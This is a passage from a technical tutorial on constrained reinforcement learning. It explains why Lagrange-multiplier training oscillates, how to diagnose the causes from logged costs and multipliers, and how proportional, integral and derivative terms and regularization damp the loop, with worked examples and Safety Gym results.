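With x = p − 0.3 and y = λ − 1, this is the product game with its sign reversed and a constant added. The solution is p = 0.3 and λ = 1. At λ = 1 all values of p give the same L, so even the correct multiplier doesn't determine the policy. When λ is just below 1, the best response is always to pull lever A, and when it is just above 1, the best response is always to pull lever B. The correct policy mixes the levers, and only the interaction between the policy and the multiplier can keep it at the right mix.

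A real agent changes network parameters instead of visit frequencies, and L is not concave even in the policy itself, as Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. Parameterization adds curvature, but not reliably where training needs it. Suppose p is a logistic function of a parameter θ. Platt and Barr's damping term is then (λ − 1) times the second derivative of p with respect to θ. Near p = 0.3 that derivative is positive, so the term damps the oscillation when λ is above 1, amplifies it when λ is below 1, and is zero at the solution.

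### Curvature from entropy

Entropy regularization adds the missing curvature. A policy's entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the available actions, and the regularized objective adds this entropy, multiplied by a small positive number τ, to the return. Lu and colleagues use the fact that entropy is strictly concave in the visit frequencies, so each λ has exactly one best policy, which changes smoothly with λ.

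In the two-lever example, the entropy term adds curvature of τ/(p(1 − p)), or about 4.8τ at the solution. The best response to λ no longer jumps from A to B, but follows

p = 1/(1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ))

This damps plain gradient steps only weakly. With τ = 0.01 the curvature is 0.048, which gives a damping ratio of only 0.024 when the step sizes are equal. Lu and colleagues get much stronger damping from it by using natural policy gradient, which measures a step by the change in action probabilities rather than in parameters. With their step size, which is proportional to 1/τ, a single update in this example takes the policy straight to its best response, so the multiplier update uses a policy that has already adjusted. With their multiplier step size of 0.01, a linear approximation suggests that each update removes about a fifth of the remaining error in λ, without overshoot. In their experiment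 the method settled, while an unregularized natural-gradient method kept oscillating for the full 1,000 updates.

Regularization changes the problem that the algorithm solves. Entropy regularization keeps some probability on poor actions, which lowers return. Many of these methods, including those of Ding and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, also add a small quadratic penalty on λ. The penalty acts as a leak in the integral term, shrinking λ slightly at each update so that only a lasting violation can hold it up. As either form of regularization shrinks to zero, so do the bias and the damping it provides. For one policy update per multiplier update, the best rate that Lu and colleagues prove implies that halving the permitted error takes roughly eleven times as many updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the policy comes close to its best response before each multiplier update, the factor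 is about four.

### Average and last iterates

Many convergence guarantees for these methods avoid the problem by describing the average of the iterates. The alternating product game shows why an average can converge while the players circle. Each step adds η times the new x to y, so after T steps

average of x = (y_T − y_0)/(ηT)

On the ellipse, y stays between −1.03 and 1.03. After 1,000 steps with η = 0.5, the average of x is therefore within 0.002 of zero, although x still swings between about −1.03 and 1.03.

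When x and y can take any value, simultaneous steps with a fixed η make y_T grow exponentially, and Gidel and colleagues note that averaging cannot repair the divergence. Choosing η = 1/√T in advance limits the growth of the distance from the saddle point to a factor of about 1.65 over the whole run, and the average then converges at a rate of 1/√T. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* that the average of alternating steps keeps the faster 1/T rate in games where each player assigns probabilities to a set of options, provided that the solution gives every option some probability.

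Plain dual ascent behaves the same way, because λ is a running sum of the errors. As long as λ stays bounded, the average error over a long run cannot stay above zero, even if the cost swings as widely at the end as at the start.

The average iterate is also hard to deploy. The guarantee usually applies to a mixture policy, which picks one of the stored policies at random and follows it. Lu and colleagues object that this requires keeping every policy from the run, and that the constraint holds only on average over the random choice, so the chosen policy may violate it badly.

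For a small problem, a program can average the visit frequencies and convert the result into one policy by dividing each μ(s, a) by the total for its state. This requires the visit frequencies of every state, which can't be computed in practice when states are camera images or joint angles. Averaging the action probabilities in each state gives a different policy because it ignores how often each stored policy visits that state. Averaging network weights takes little compute, but behavior is not linear in the weights, and Moskovitz and colleagues call the approach ineffective for deep networks.

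One example is a simulated two-legged walker that must walk while keeping its height below a limit. The training curves look stable when averaged over several random seeds, but in a single run the walker switches between walking normally and lying on the ground. A mixture of those two policies might satisfy the limit on average, but it would never produce a walker that crouches and walks at the same time. To get that policy, the last iterate itself has to converge, which requires added curvature or a different kind of step, such as an optimistic or extragradient one.

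## Measuring oscillation and finding its cause in a training run

A weakly damped loop can make the cost curve swing around the limit, but small batches, a changing environment or a faulty cost critic can produce similar curves. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, collecting more episodes per batch reduces noise but adds no damping.

### What to log

Five numbers per multiplier update are enough for most diagnoses: the average episode cost of the batch, λ, the integral term, the return and the cost critic's prediction.

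The recorded cost should be unsmoothed, because a moving average over one full cycle flattens a regular wave completely, and an average over half a cycle removes about a third of its height. The spread of costs within the batch is also worth recording, because it shows how large the sampling noise is.

Under plain dual ascent, the integral term is λ. They differ when the controller has other terms or a cap on λ, and a growing gap between them is a sign of windup. The return distinguishes a safe, useful policy from one that is merely over-conservative.

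Some failures are hard to explain without the critic's predicted cost. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), one cost critic's prediction drifted to about −800, although the possible range was 0 to 100. The policy kept shifting toward actions with a lower predicted cost, nothing bounded the prediction from below, and the return collapsed. Setting a floor of zero on the prediction prevented this. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) warns that an inaccurate cost critic can also make λ fluctuate or drift, which may leave the penalty too weak. Critics usually predict discounted cost, so a fair check compares the prediction with the discounted cost of the same episodes.

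### Violation metrics

Let e_k be the measured cost minus the limit at update k, in a run of K updates.

- The violation rate is the share of updates with e_k above zero.
- The mean violation size is the average of e_k over those updates only.
- The cumulative violation is the sum of max(0, e_k) over all updates, which equals K times the rate times the mean size.
- The period is the number of updates from one upward crossing of the limit to the next. If the curve is noisy, its correlation with a shifted copy of itself gives a better estimate, because the correlation peaks when the shift equals one period.
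- The lag is the shift at which the λ curve best matches the cost curve.

Here is an invented series with a limit of 25, α = 0.02 and λ starting at 1.0.

| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured cost | 30 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Violation | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| λ after the update | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

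The average cost is 25, so on average the run meets the limit. But the violation rate is 50%, the mean violation size is 10 and the cumulative violation is 40. If the pattern repeats, the period is eight updates, and λ peaks about two updates, or a quarter of a cycle, after the cost. A run with a cost of 25 at every update would have the same average and no violations.

The final cost can be misleading in the same way. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, trained teams of agents mostly inside a learned simulator. On a four-legged robot with a cost limit of 25, their method's average cost was 83 at 800,000 steps and 17.4 at the end of the run, after a million steps. The excess over the limit, summed over all episodes, reached about 14,500. A comparison method that earned far less reward had almost no excess over the same number of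 steps.

### Why violations cancel in the theory

Many theoretical guarantees have this weakness too. They bound regret, the sum of a method's errors over all episodes of a run. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average error per episode tends to zero. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two versions. For the constraint, weak regret sums all the errors, so an episode far below the limit compensates for one above it. A method that violates the constraint in every second episode can therefore have a weak regret of zero. Strong regret sums only the positive errors, as the cumulative violation does.

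*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the cancellation to the methods' oscillation, which keeps individual policies from coming close to satisfying the constraint, so a better proof could not remove the cancellation.

To bound strong regret, Müller and colleagues damp the oscillation with an entropy bonus and a quadratic penalty on λ. They prove that strong regret over K episodes is at most a constant C times K^0.93, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each episode that violates the constraint by at least ε adds at least ε to the strong regret, so at most CK^0.93/ε episodes can do so. Their share of all episodes therefore goes to zero, but halving the bound on that share takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes.

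In simulation, the method did better than this bound, with settings chosen by experiment. The test problem had five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The researchers deliberately made the reward and constraint conflict, because a randomly drawn constraint is often easy to satisfy. The plain method kept violating the constraint for the whole run, while the regularized one settled. However, the plain method looked better when measured by weak regret. A larger learning rate made the plain method's oscillation faster but no smaller. The policy and multiplier shared that learning rate, so changing it left the step-size ratio r almost unchanged, and therefore also the damping ratio ζ of the linear loop.

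### Five causes and how to test for them

The logged curves usually narrow the search to one or two candidates.

| Cause | Cost | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Underdamped control | Regular wave around the limit | The same wave, a quarter period later |
| Sampling noise | Irregular scatter without a period | Small random steps |
| Unattainable limit | Levels off above the limit | Rises steadily and never falls |
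| Windup | Long violation, then a long stretch far below the limit | Far too high when the violation ends |
| Changing environment | Follows an outside cycle or event | Follows the same cycle with a delay |

The test for sampling noise needs no further training. If the costs of n episodes have a standard deviation of s, their average has a standard error of s/√n. With s = 20 and 30 episodes, that is 3.7. A steady policy whose true cost equals the limit still has a violation rate of about 50%, because about half of its measured averages exceed the limit. If the noise is roughly normal, these violations average 0.8 standard errors above the limit, or 2.9 in this example, so noise alone would not explain a mean violation of 10. Shmueli and Shperberg update the multiplier from a single episode, for which the standard error would be 20. Collecting four times as many episodes per batch can confirm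 the diagnosis, because it should halve the scatter if noise is the cause.

Noise can also keep a weakly damped loop oscillating. Baelde shows that additive gradient noise widens the scatter without changing how fast an oscillation decays. Such noise therefore doesn't affect whether the loop is stable, so a larger batch cannot stabilize an unstable loop.

One way to test whether the environment is changing is to freeze the policy and measure its cost for one or two of the suspected cycles. If the cost moves by more than the noise, the environment is changing. The agent's own learning can also alter the loop, and Zhang and colleagues trace oscillation partly to this drift. Freezing the policy removes that drift from the test, so it's also worth comparing the oscillation period early and late in training, since the period stays the same if the loop hasn't changed.

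If the frozen policy has a steady cost, underdamped control is the most likely cause of a regular oscillation. The frequency of the linear loop is proportional to √(ηα), so quadrupling α should halve the period, whereas a cycle that comes from outside the loop would keep the same period. Another test is to hold λ at its average over a few cycles. An oscillation caused by the loop should then die out, although the cost may drift to one side if the task has little curvature.

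A steadily rising λ is harder to interpret, because the limit may be out of reach, λ may be rising too slowly, or the critic may be wrong. Several runs with λ fixed at different values help separate these explanations. Shmueli and Shperberg did this in a StarCraft battle of eight soldiers against eight, where the cost counted lost soldiers and the limit was zero. Their algorithm rescales the reward and cost advantages, so λ = 1 gives the two equal weight.

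| Multiplier | Average cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned, 0.54 by the end | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

None of these weights achieved zero losses within the training budget. At λ = 5 the agents learned to avoid combat until time ran out. The cost then included the survivors as well, so a larger penalty does not always lower the cost.

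The same test gave a different result for a simulated two-legged robot with a cost limit of 5. With a learned multiplier, the cost ended at 3.6 times the limit, but all six runs with λ fixed at 1 met the limit and earned about the same reward. The limit was therefore attainable, and the learned λ had risen too slowly. If the cost barely changes at any λ, the critic is the next thing to check. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a one-step problem in which the critic does not identify an unsafe action as unsafe. The multiplier grows without bound and the policy stays unsafe, because no weight on the predicted cost favors the safe action.

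One can test for windup by restarting training from a checkpoint saved just as the violation ended, with the integral term reset to the average λ from late in the run. If the long over-conservative stretch disappears, accumulated error caused it. Windup and weak damping can occur together, as they did in the worked run.

### A mismatch between the cost critic and the measured cost

Baelde identifies a sixth cause in the design of all three codebases he compares. The policy learns from the cost critic, but λ follows the measured cost, and the two can differ when the policy's effect on cost changes over time. In online advertising, for instance, the same bid buys a different number of views at 3 a.m. than at 9 p.m. Measured spending reflects the change at once, but a critic trained on past data lags behind.

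Suppose that c, the sensitivity of the cost to the policy in the linear loop, varies periodically, and that the policy update uses the value c_p while the multiplier update uses c_m. With x and y again the deviations from the saddle point, the energy V = αx² + ηy² changes at the rate

dV/dt = −2ηαax² + 2ηα(c_m − c_p)xy

If c_m and c_p are equal, the second term disappears and V can only fall, however strongly they vary together. If they differ, the second term can add energy. The product xy completes two cycles for every cycle of x and y, so a mismatch that varies at twice the loop's natural frequency can keep the same sign as xy and continuously add energy to the oscillation. The multiplier then oscillates at half the frequency of the mismatch.

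Let h be the depth of the mismatch, meaning that c_m − c_p varies between −hc and +hc. Averaged over a cycle, the swing grows at the rate hω₀/4 − ηa/2, where ω₀ = c√(ηα) is the natural frequency. The first part is the energy supply and the second is the damping. The swing grows when

h > 4ζ ≈ 2a/(c√r)

At the settings of the worked run, the dangerous mismatch has a period of about 315 updates, half the natural period, and the threshold is h = 0.18. In Baelde's calculations, swings died out at h = 0.15 but grew at h = 0.20, and at h = 0.30 they doubled about every 2,300 updates. Swings still died out when c varied by 90% in both updates together.

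The tolerance shrinks as the multiplier gets faster, from about 0.6 at r = 10 to 0.06 at r = 1,000. The resonance cannot occur when r is below about (a/c)², because the threshold then exceeds the largest mismatch possible without reversing the sign of c. Irregular variation is less dangerous than a regular cycle. When Baelde spread the mismatch over a band of frequencies 32 times as wide as the loop's decay rate, the threshold more than tripled.

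A slow critic alone can create the mismatch. If the critic adapts with a time constant of 50 updates and c varies with a period of 315 updates, the mismatch has about 70% of the amplitude of the variation in c. With OmniSafe's default step sizes and c near 1, the resonant period is about 970 updates. At one to ten minutes per update, this is between 16 hours and a week, so a daily cycle could set off the resonance.

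Baelde tested the prediction on the same small agent whose effective step-size ratio he had measured. It uses soft actor-critic, which trains a policy through critics learned from stored experience. The task had a single step with one continuous action, whose cost rose and fell periodically. The critic learned from the last 5,000 steps, which covered many cycles, so it averaged out the variation, while λ followed the recent measured cost. Baelde counted a run as locked in when λ oscillated at half the frequency of the mismatch with an amplitude above 0.4. Without variation in the cost, the amplitude was about 0.16.

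The table gives the results for r = 100 and a mismatch depth of 0.4. The PID agent adds only a proportional term to plain dual ascent. The third agent's critic also received the phase of the cycle, so that both updates reflected the same variation.

| Mismatch frequency relative to twice the natural frequency | Plain: locked in | PID: locked in | Informed critic: locked in | Plain: return | PID: return | Informed critic: return |
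|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0.211 | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| 0.87 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0.219 | 0.225 | 0.229 |
| 1.03 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0.227 | 0.232 | 0.238 |
| 1.19 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.243 |
| 1.43 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0.246 | 0.247 | 0.245 |

In total, the plain update locked in for 29 of 50 seeds and PID for 2 of 50. The informed critic never locked in, here or in 50 further runs under other settings. The average cost met the constraint at all five frequencies, so the damage appeared only in the return, which was 0.248 without the variation. In a log, this resonance appears as a swing in λ with twice the period of the environment's cycle, whereas a direct response to the environment would have the same period.

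The linear analysis correctly predicted that lock-in would become rarer at lower r. At a depth of 0.4 and the most dangerous frequency, none of ten seeds locked in at r = 10. But the analysis put the PID threshold at 0.30, which implied that at least six of ten seeds would lock in at that frequency with r = 100, and none did. Baelde attributes the error to the projection at zero, which the linear model leaves out. The changing cost also drives λ directly, pushing it to zero about a quarter of the time, which interrupts the build-up. For the plain agent, the projection instead caused lock-in at some frequencies where the linear model predicted stability.

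The theory also assumes, like the linear loop, a single policy parameter and plain gradient steps, and it doesn't cover several unrelated cycles at once. The experiment used a one-step task, and nobody has yet shown the resonance on a standard benchmark. Using a critic for the policy and measured cost for λ does not cause oscillation by itself. Shmueli and Shperberg combined them with a multiplier step size of 0.00001 and saw no oscillation on three simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25.

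Baelde mainly recommends using the same cost estimate for both updates. The simplest way is to update λ from the critic's prediction, but any lasting bias in the critic then carries over to λ. If the critic's prediction is 5 too low, the true cost settles 5 above the limit. Baelde considers this acceptable because the measured cost reveals the offset, and shifting the limit corrects it. Shmueli and Shperberg's results are a reason for caution, because their model underestimated the real cost in the StarCraft battle by about a third. A multiplier updated from predicted cost reached only 0.22, compared with 0.54 from measured cost. An average of 2.49 soldiers were lost instead of 2.05, although that difference is within the spread of three runs. Giving the critic the phase of the cycle, as Baelde did in the experiment, avoids the problem because λ still follows the measured cost, but it works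 only if the designer knows what drives the cycle and can supply it as an input.

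## Adding proportional and derivative terms to the multiplier

When the loop appears underdamped in the logs, the remedy is to add damping. Stooke and colleagues do this by making λ depend on the latest error and on how fast the cost is rising, as well as on the sum of past errors. Their rule replaces only the multiplier update in PPO-Lagrangian and needs no measurement beyond the average episode cost.

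### The algorithm line by line

The user chooses three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, none of them negative. The program starts with a running sum I of zero and a previous cost of zero, then repeats five lines after every batch:

1. error = J_C − d
2. rise = max(0, J_C − previous cost)
3. I = max(0, I + error)
4. λ = max(0, K_P × error + K_I × I + K_D × rise)
5. previous cost = J_C

With K_P and K_D at zero, this is plain dual ascent with α = K_I.

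The projection in line 2 sets the derivative term to zero when the cost falls, so the term can resist increases in cost without slowing decreases. The projection in line 3 stops a long safe stretch from building up a negative sum, which would delay the penalty the next time the cost exceeded the limit. Line 4 needs its own projection because the proportional term is negative whenever the cost is below the limit. It then pulls λ below the integral term, and could pull it below zero without the projection.

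The next table continues the drone example with K_I = 0.02 and invented gains of K_P = K_D = 0.05. The integral term starts at 1.9, and the batch before the first row had a cost of 34.

| Measured cost | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | λ | λ under plain dual ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.75 | 2.20 | 0.30 | 3.25 | 2.20 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.55 | 2.30 |
| 22 | −0.15 | 2.24 | 0 | 2.09 | 2.24 |
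| 24 | −0.05 | 2.22 | 0.10 | 2.27 | 2.22 |

In the second batch, the cost exceeds the limit by 5, but λ is already falling, whereas plain dual ascent would still raise it. In the last batch, the cost is below the limit but rising, so the derivative term adds slightly to the penalty.

OmniSafe's code follows the same rule with small changes. It multiplies each error by K_I before adding it to the sum, smooths the proportional and derivative terms, and can cap λ. Its built-in documentation, however, gives a formula that adds all three terms to the previous λ, which would produce a different controller. The proportional term would accumulate and become integral control, the derivative term would become proportional control, and the integral term would accumulate twice, adding another quarter cycle of delay.

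### How the proportional term adds friction

In continuous time, a proportional term with gain β adds β times the constraint's rate of change to the multiplier equation:

dλ/dt = αg + β dg/dt, where dg/dt = ∇gᵀ(dx/dt)

Differentiating the policy equation, as Platt and Barr did, produces the term −(dλ/dt)∇g. With the new dλ/dt, that term contains the old spring force, −αg∇g, and a second part, −β∇g∇gᵀ(dx/dt). The second part is proportional to the velocity, so it joins the damping matrix:

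d²x/dt² + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ) dx/dt + αg∇g = 0

The added matrix never produces negative friction, because for any velocity v the product vᵀ∇g∇gᵀv is the square of ∇gᵀv. The oscillation loses an extra β(dg/dt)² of Platt and Barr's energy per unit of time. This friction acts only while the cost is changing, so it doesn't resist movement among behaviors with the same cost. It also leaves the solution unchanged, since both g and its rate of change are zero there.

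In the linear loop, the proportional gain replaces the curvature a by a + K_P c², so the damping ratio becomes

ζ ≈ (a + K_P c²)/(2c√r)

The stability condition αc² < a relaxes in the same way, to αc² < a + K_P c². A user can now choose the damping separately from the multiplier's speed, even on a task with no curvature.

### The worked run with a proportional gain

The worked run had a = b = c = 1 and r = 100, which gives ζ = (1 + K_P)/20. Critical damping therefore requires K_P = 19. The value is exact for the discrete updates as well, where both eigenvalues of the step matrix equal 0.99. Starting from θ = 0 and an integral term of zero, the error after t updates is

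(1 − t/110) × 0.99ᵗ

The violation ends at update 110. About 100 updates later, the cost reaches its lowest point, 0.11 below the limit, compared with 0.87 below under plain dual ascent. The next table shows results for other gains, with everything else unchanged.

| K_P | ζ | First λ | Violation ends at update | Cumulative violation | Largest fall below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 162 | 103 | 0.87 |
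| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 146 | 78 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 9 | 131 | 60 | 0.27 |
| 19 | 1 | 19 | 110 | 40 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 5 | 100 | Never; halved after 7 | 10 | None |

Critical damping stops the cycling, but the cost still falls below the limit once. The proportional term is zero at the solution, so the integral term alone must supply λ⋆ = 1, which requires the errors over the whole run to sum to 10. At K_P = 19, the sum has reached 40 by the time the violation ends, so later costs below the limit must cancel the excess 30. At K_P = 100, the total is exactly 10 and the cost never falls below the limit.

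The drawback is that λ starts very high. At K_P = 19, the first multiplier is nineteen times the correct value, although λ also reached 10.3 under plain dual ascent later in the run. In a deep network, such a sudden penalty can push the agent into doing nothing. Smoothing the proportional term reduces the initial λ. If the term is a moving average that starts at zero and keeps 95% of its old value at each update, the first λ is about 1 and the term takes 14 updates to reach half its full size.

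Noise is a more lasting problem. Suppose each cost measurement is off by about 0.1. Plain dual ascent multiplies that error by α, so λ moves by 0.01. With K_P = 19, λ moves by 1.9, nearly twice its correct value, and with K_P = 100 it moves by 10. The extra damping does help against slow disturbances. In the linear model without a proportional term, moving the constraint level up and down by 0.1 at the worst frequency made λ swing by 22. With K_P = 19, λ swings by at most about 3.8 at any frequency.

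The proportional term helps less when the agent reaches the cost limit from below with λ still at zero. In that case, it reduces the peak violation from 0.09 to 0.04.

### The quadratic penalty

Platt and Barr had already found another way to add this friction. They kept the plain multiplier update and added a penalty of ½ρg² to the objective, where ρ sets the strength. The damping matrix then becomes

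A + ρ∇g∇gᵀ + ρg∇²g

For any ρ above some threshold, this matrix is positive definite at a constrained minimum, so trajectories that start close enough settle there. The signal-decoding problem oscillated without damping, but a damping strength of 0.2 was enough for both a small and a larger version, and any value from 0.02 to 2 worked.

Stooke and colleagues list two advantages of the proportional term over the penalty: it leaves the policy gradient's formula unchanged, and it avoids the extra term ρg∇²g, which can reduce damping depending on the constraint's curvature. The second advantage is only a matter of notation, because under proportional control λ is the integral term plus βg. Since λ multiplies ∇²g inside A, the same term appears there as βg∇²g.

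Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that for equality constraints the two methods produce identical policy parameters at every step if K_P = ρ, the starting values match, and the policy takes one gradient step per multiplier update. The result also holds when the policy steps use Adam. For inequality constraints, the two methods can follow different paths because they apply the projection at different points, but both can converge to the same solutions.

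The equivalence also means that results about the penalty apply to the proportional gain. Above a finite value of K_P, which is 19 in the worked run, the eigenvalues near a well-behaved solution become real and oscillation stops. The same paper shows that the problem becomes ill-conditioned as the gain grows further, so some directions settle far more slowly than others. At K_P = 1,000 in the worked run, the proportional term removes nearly all of the violation at once, but the integral term then takes about 7,000 updates to make up half of its remaining shortfall. When K_P reaches just under 2,000, the policy step becomes too large and the loop diverges.

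PPO takes several policy steps after each multiplier update, and the equivalence covers only the first. An explicit penalty would weaken as the cost fell during the later steps, whereas the multiplier stays fixed until the next batch. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit penalty in such cases. In reinforcement learning, that would require a fresh estimate of the cost after each policy step, which PPO doesn't normally make.

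In the classical version of the penalty method, ρ is also the multiplier step size. Baelde points out the drawback that damping and speed then rise together. With ρ = α = 0.1 in the worked run, the penalty raises ζ only from 0.050 to 0.055.

### What the derivative term anticipates

The derivative term responds before the cost reaches the limit. If the cost is 15 and rising by 2 per batch towards a limit of 25, the error is still negative and the integral term is shrinking, but the derivative term already adds 2K_D to λ. This slows the rise in cost and gives an engineer more time to intervene.

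It doesn't work by adding friction, however. Stooke and colleagues derive the dynamics with a derivative gain of κ and no projection:

B d²x/dt² + A dx/dt + (αg + κq)∇g = 0, with B = I + κ∇g∇gᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and q is the curvature of the constraint along the direction of motion, multiplied by the squared speed. The matrix B acts as extra mass in the direction in which the cost changes, making motion in that direction harder to start and to stop. In the linear loop, this is equivalent to dividing the policy step size by 1 + ηK_D c², which lowers the damping ratio.

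The term κq is the predictive part. When the cost curves upwards along the path, κq pushes the policy towards lower cost before the full increase appears. The paper warns that using curvature may also cause instability.

*SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) explains the extra mass geometrically. For equality constraints, the derivative term changes the measure of distance between policies, so that moves count as longer if they change the constraint value. As the gain goes to infinity, the policy can move only along surfaces of constant constraint value. An unprojected derivative term would therefore slow the correction of a violation as much as its growth, so line 2 of the algorithm counts only increases.

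The derivative term is very sensitive to noise because it subtracts one noisy measurement from another. If each batch average has a standard error of 3.7, as in the earlier noise example, the difference between two of them has a standard error of 5.2, which would hide a real rise of 0.5 per batch. The projection also turns noise into a constant penalty because it keeps the positive errors and discards the negative ones. Even if the true cost never changed, the rise computed in line 2 would average about 2.1.

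Stooke and colleagues therefore compare a moving average of the cost with its value 15 updates earlier. The average keeps 90% of its old value at each update. If the noise is independent between batches, a steady rise of 0.5 per batch appears as a difference of 7.5, with a standard error of 1.1. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 70 times that of the difference between consecutive batches, but the signal lags by several updates.

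The derivative term also amplifies any systematic difference between the cost estimate used to update the policy and the one used to update λ, so Baelde considers the term harmless only when both updates use the same estimate.

### Which versions have a convergence proof

The controller with only proportional and integral terms has stronger convergence guarantees. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that, with suitable settings, it converges to any local solution that meets standard regularity conditions if it starts close enough to that solution. Their proof assumes exact gradients and one policy step per multiplier update. For convex problems with linear equality constraints, they also prove convergence from any starting point.

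No such proof covers the full rule with a derivative term in deep reinforcement learning. Centorrino and colleagues prove convergence for all three terms together, but only in continuous time and with the derivative term acting on equality constraints. A cost limit is an inequality constraint, for which the derivative term depends on the policy's velocity, and that velocity depends on the projected λ. The velocity therefore appears on both sides of its own equation, on one side inside a function with a kink. They call the design of a PID rule for this case an open problem and describe the rule used in reinforcement learning as a heuristic.

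### Rescaling the objective and the gradients

Dividing the objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues do to keep policy steps small, amounts to giving the cost a weight u between 0 and 1:

(J − λJ_C)/(1 + λ) = (1 − u)J − uJ_C, with u = λ/(1 + λ)

At λ = 19, for example, the cost gets 95% of the weight. The paper uses the rescaling for the plain baseline too, so the rescaling doesn't explain the difference between the methods.

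The rescaling also limits how fast the policy can correct a violation. In the worked run, a λ of 19 moved the policy by 0.019 in the first update. With rescaling, the policy moves by less than 0.001 per update however large λ becomes, so ending the initial violation of 1 takes more than 1,000 updates. Near the saddle point, dividing by 1 + λ⋆ has the same effect as reducing the policy step size. In the example, this doubles r and raises the gain needed for critical damping from 19 to about 27.

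The numerical scale of the rewards causes another difficulty. If every reward becomes ten times larger, the best policy stays the same but λ⋆ is also ten times larger, and so are all the gains needed for the same training behavior. To remove this dependence, Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradient lengths:

‖∇J‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

Reward and cost then contribute equally to the policy step when λ = 1, whatever their units, so 1 is a natural starting value for λ.

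They tested the ratio on a simple navigation task, PointGoal1, with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The cost limit was 25, with K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1. Without the ratio, multiplying the rewards by ten had the same effect as dividing the gains by ten. With it, the curves for cost, return and λ were nearly the same at all three scales. A variant that compared changes in the policy's action probabilities, instead of gradient lengths, also worked but gave less uniform results.

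### An order for setting the gains

Stooke and colleagues tuned their gains by hand and give no procedure. The linear loop suggests the following order.

1. Fix the units of reward and cost, and decide on the rescaling and the gradient ratio. Any later change alters the meaning of every gain.
2. Set K_P and K_D to zero and choose K_I so that an ordinary noisy batch hardly moves λ. With a standard error of 3.7, K_I = 0.02 moves it by about 0.07.
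3. Train until the cost oscillates and measure the period N in updates. Critical damping needs a K_P of roughly K_I × N/π. In the worked run, 0.1 × 630/π gives 20, against the exact value of 19.
4. Approach that value from below, for example starting at half of it, and watch how much λ jumps between batches. If the jumps are large compared with λ itself, smooth the proportional term or lower K_I. Dividing K_I by four doubles the period and therefore halves the K_P needed.
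5. Add K_D last, and only if the cost still overshoots as it rises to the limit or someone needs time to react to the rise.

The formula in step 3 needs no estimate of a, c or η, because the period already reflects them. It slightly overestimates K_P because it ignores the task's own damping. It also assumes that λ stays above zero for the whole cycle, so the period should be measured in a part of the run where it does. The same gains may not suit another task, and in later benchmark tests the method needed careful tuning to do consistently better.

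### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues compared the controllers on four Safety Gym tasks. Each task's name ends with its difficulty level, a number that sets the density and type of hazards.

| Task | Robot | Goal | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Point, the simplest robot | Reach a series of goals | 25 |
| CarButton1 | Car | Press buttons | 50 |
| DoggoGoal2 | Four-legged robot with 12 joints | Reach a series of goals | 50 |
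| DoggoButton1 | The same four-legged robot | Press buttons | 200 |

All agents used PPO and a policy network with a memory layer. Each batch held 128 steps from each of 104 parallel simulations, or 13,312 steps. Training lasted up to 40 million steps, or about 3,000 multiplier updates. Unconstrained PPO far exceeded every limit, so the constraints were not trivial.

On each task, the researchers varied K_I over several orders of magnitude and combined every value with a K_P of 0, 0.25 or 1. They averaged four runs per setting and compared the final return with the cumulative violation over training.

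On DoggoGoal2, plain dual ascent with a small K_I produced large, slow cost oscillations. Adding a proportional term with a K_P of 0.25 or 1 reduced most of them to the level of the noise when K_I was above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high as long as K_I was below 0.1. The proportional term also gave combinations of high return and low cumulative violation that no setting of plain dual ascent achieved.

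The proportional term also lowered the cumulative violation on the other three tasks, again when K_I was below 0.1. Above that value, the integral term dominated and K_P made little difference. In separate runs on DoggoButton1 with K_I = 0.01, setting K_P to 1 damped the oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 while the agent kept a good return.

The paper shows these results only as curves and scatter plots, so it gives no percentage by which violations fell. The pattern is the same in all four tasks, but four runs per setting is a small sample because individual runs vary.

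### Why a faster integral term cost reward

On DoggoGoal2, raising K_I enough to remove the oscillations of plain dual ascent also lowered the return. An experiment on DoggoButton1 helps explain why. The researchers compared plain dual ascent at K_I = 0.001, the same K_I with a proportional term, and plain dual ascent at K_I = 0.1. Raising K_I to 0.1 removed the cost oscillations, and adding the proportional term removed most of them. But over the first 500 updates, the cost weight u swung between its extremes at the higher K_I, while it stayed fairly steady with the proportional term.

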